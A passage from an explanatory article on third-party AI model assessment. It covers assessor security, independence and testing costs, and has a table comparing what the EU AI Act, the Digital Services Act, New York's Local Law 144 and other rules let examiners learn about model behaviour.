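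Every outside assessor is another target for thieves. In 2026, attackers stole a METR key that gave access to public models, and attackers later probed METR's internet-facing systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. The precautions it described in February include letting researchers see transcripts only from models they are authorised to use (METR, 2026). Having assessors work on the audited company's hardware reduces the risk further.

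Working from desks inside the company makes independence harder, though. In Krywko's article, Lilian Edwards, an emeritus professor of law at Newcastle University, called this "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Some White House officials and AI executives already consider existing evaluators too close to the top AI companies, according to Curi. The evaluator METR says it takes no funding from these companies but acknowledges that they have provided free access and computing credits.

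The cost of testing depends heavily on the question. If one run of an agent on a long task costs a dollar, estimating a failure rate near 50 per cent to within a percentage point would cost about 10,000 dollars. Three million runs without a failure would cost 3 million dollars, and the assessor would have to pay again for the next version. Staff also cost money, and METR raised commitments of about 71 million dollars in six months. Desai warns that if assessments become too expensive, smaller developers will go without them.

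### Which questions each rule can answer

The table compares what examiners can learn about the behaviour of a learned model if the company complies in full.

| Rule or arrangement | Main access | One input | Average | Every input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk systems (Article 74) | Documents, data and tests, then source code | Yes, by testing | Yes, by testing | Not from source code alone |
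| AI Act, certified systems (Annex VII) | The same kinds of evidence, then the trained model | Yes | Yes | Sometimes, for small networks |
| AI Act, general-purpose models (Article 92) | Queries and other technical means | Yes | Yes, for the inputs tested | No |
| Digital Services Act | Documents, algorithms, databases | Yes | Yes, including real use | No |
| Local Law 144 | Past outcomes or test data | No | Yes, for the people in the data | No |
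| Illinois SB 315 | The developer's safety procedures | Not by itself | Not by itself | No |
| Federal pre-release testing | The model before release | Yes | Yes, for the inputs tested | No |
| Assessors inside the company | Internal models, tools and records | Yes | Yes, including internal use | No |

A "yes" for one input means that the examiner can find the answer, but the person it concerns may not be able to. Article 86 of the AI Act entitles people to an explanation of the part a high-risk system played in certain decisions about them, but it does not entitle them to run the system again with a different age or address. Under Local Law 144, a rejected candidate gets the average for a group and nothing about their own application.

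The column for every input is nearly empty, partly because of the law and partly because of the state of the science. For a small network like the aircraft one, a right to the weights could let an auditor prove how it behaves on every input, and Annex VII is the only rule in the table that mentions weights. Regulators could not yet prove this for a large language model, even if they all had its weights.
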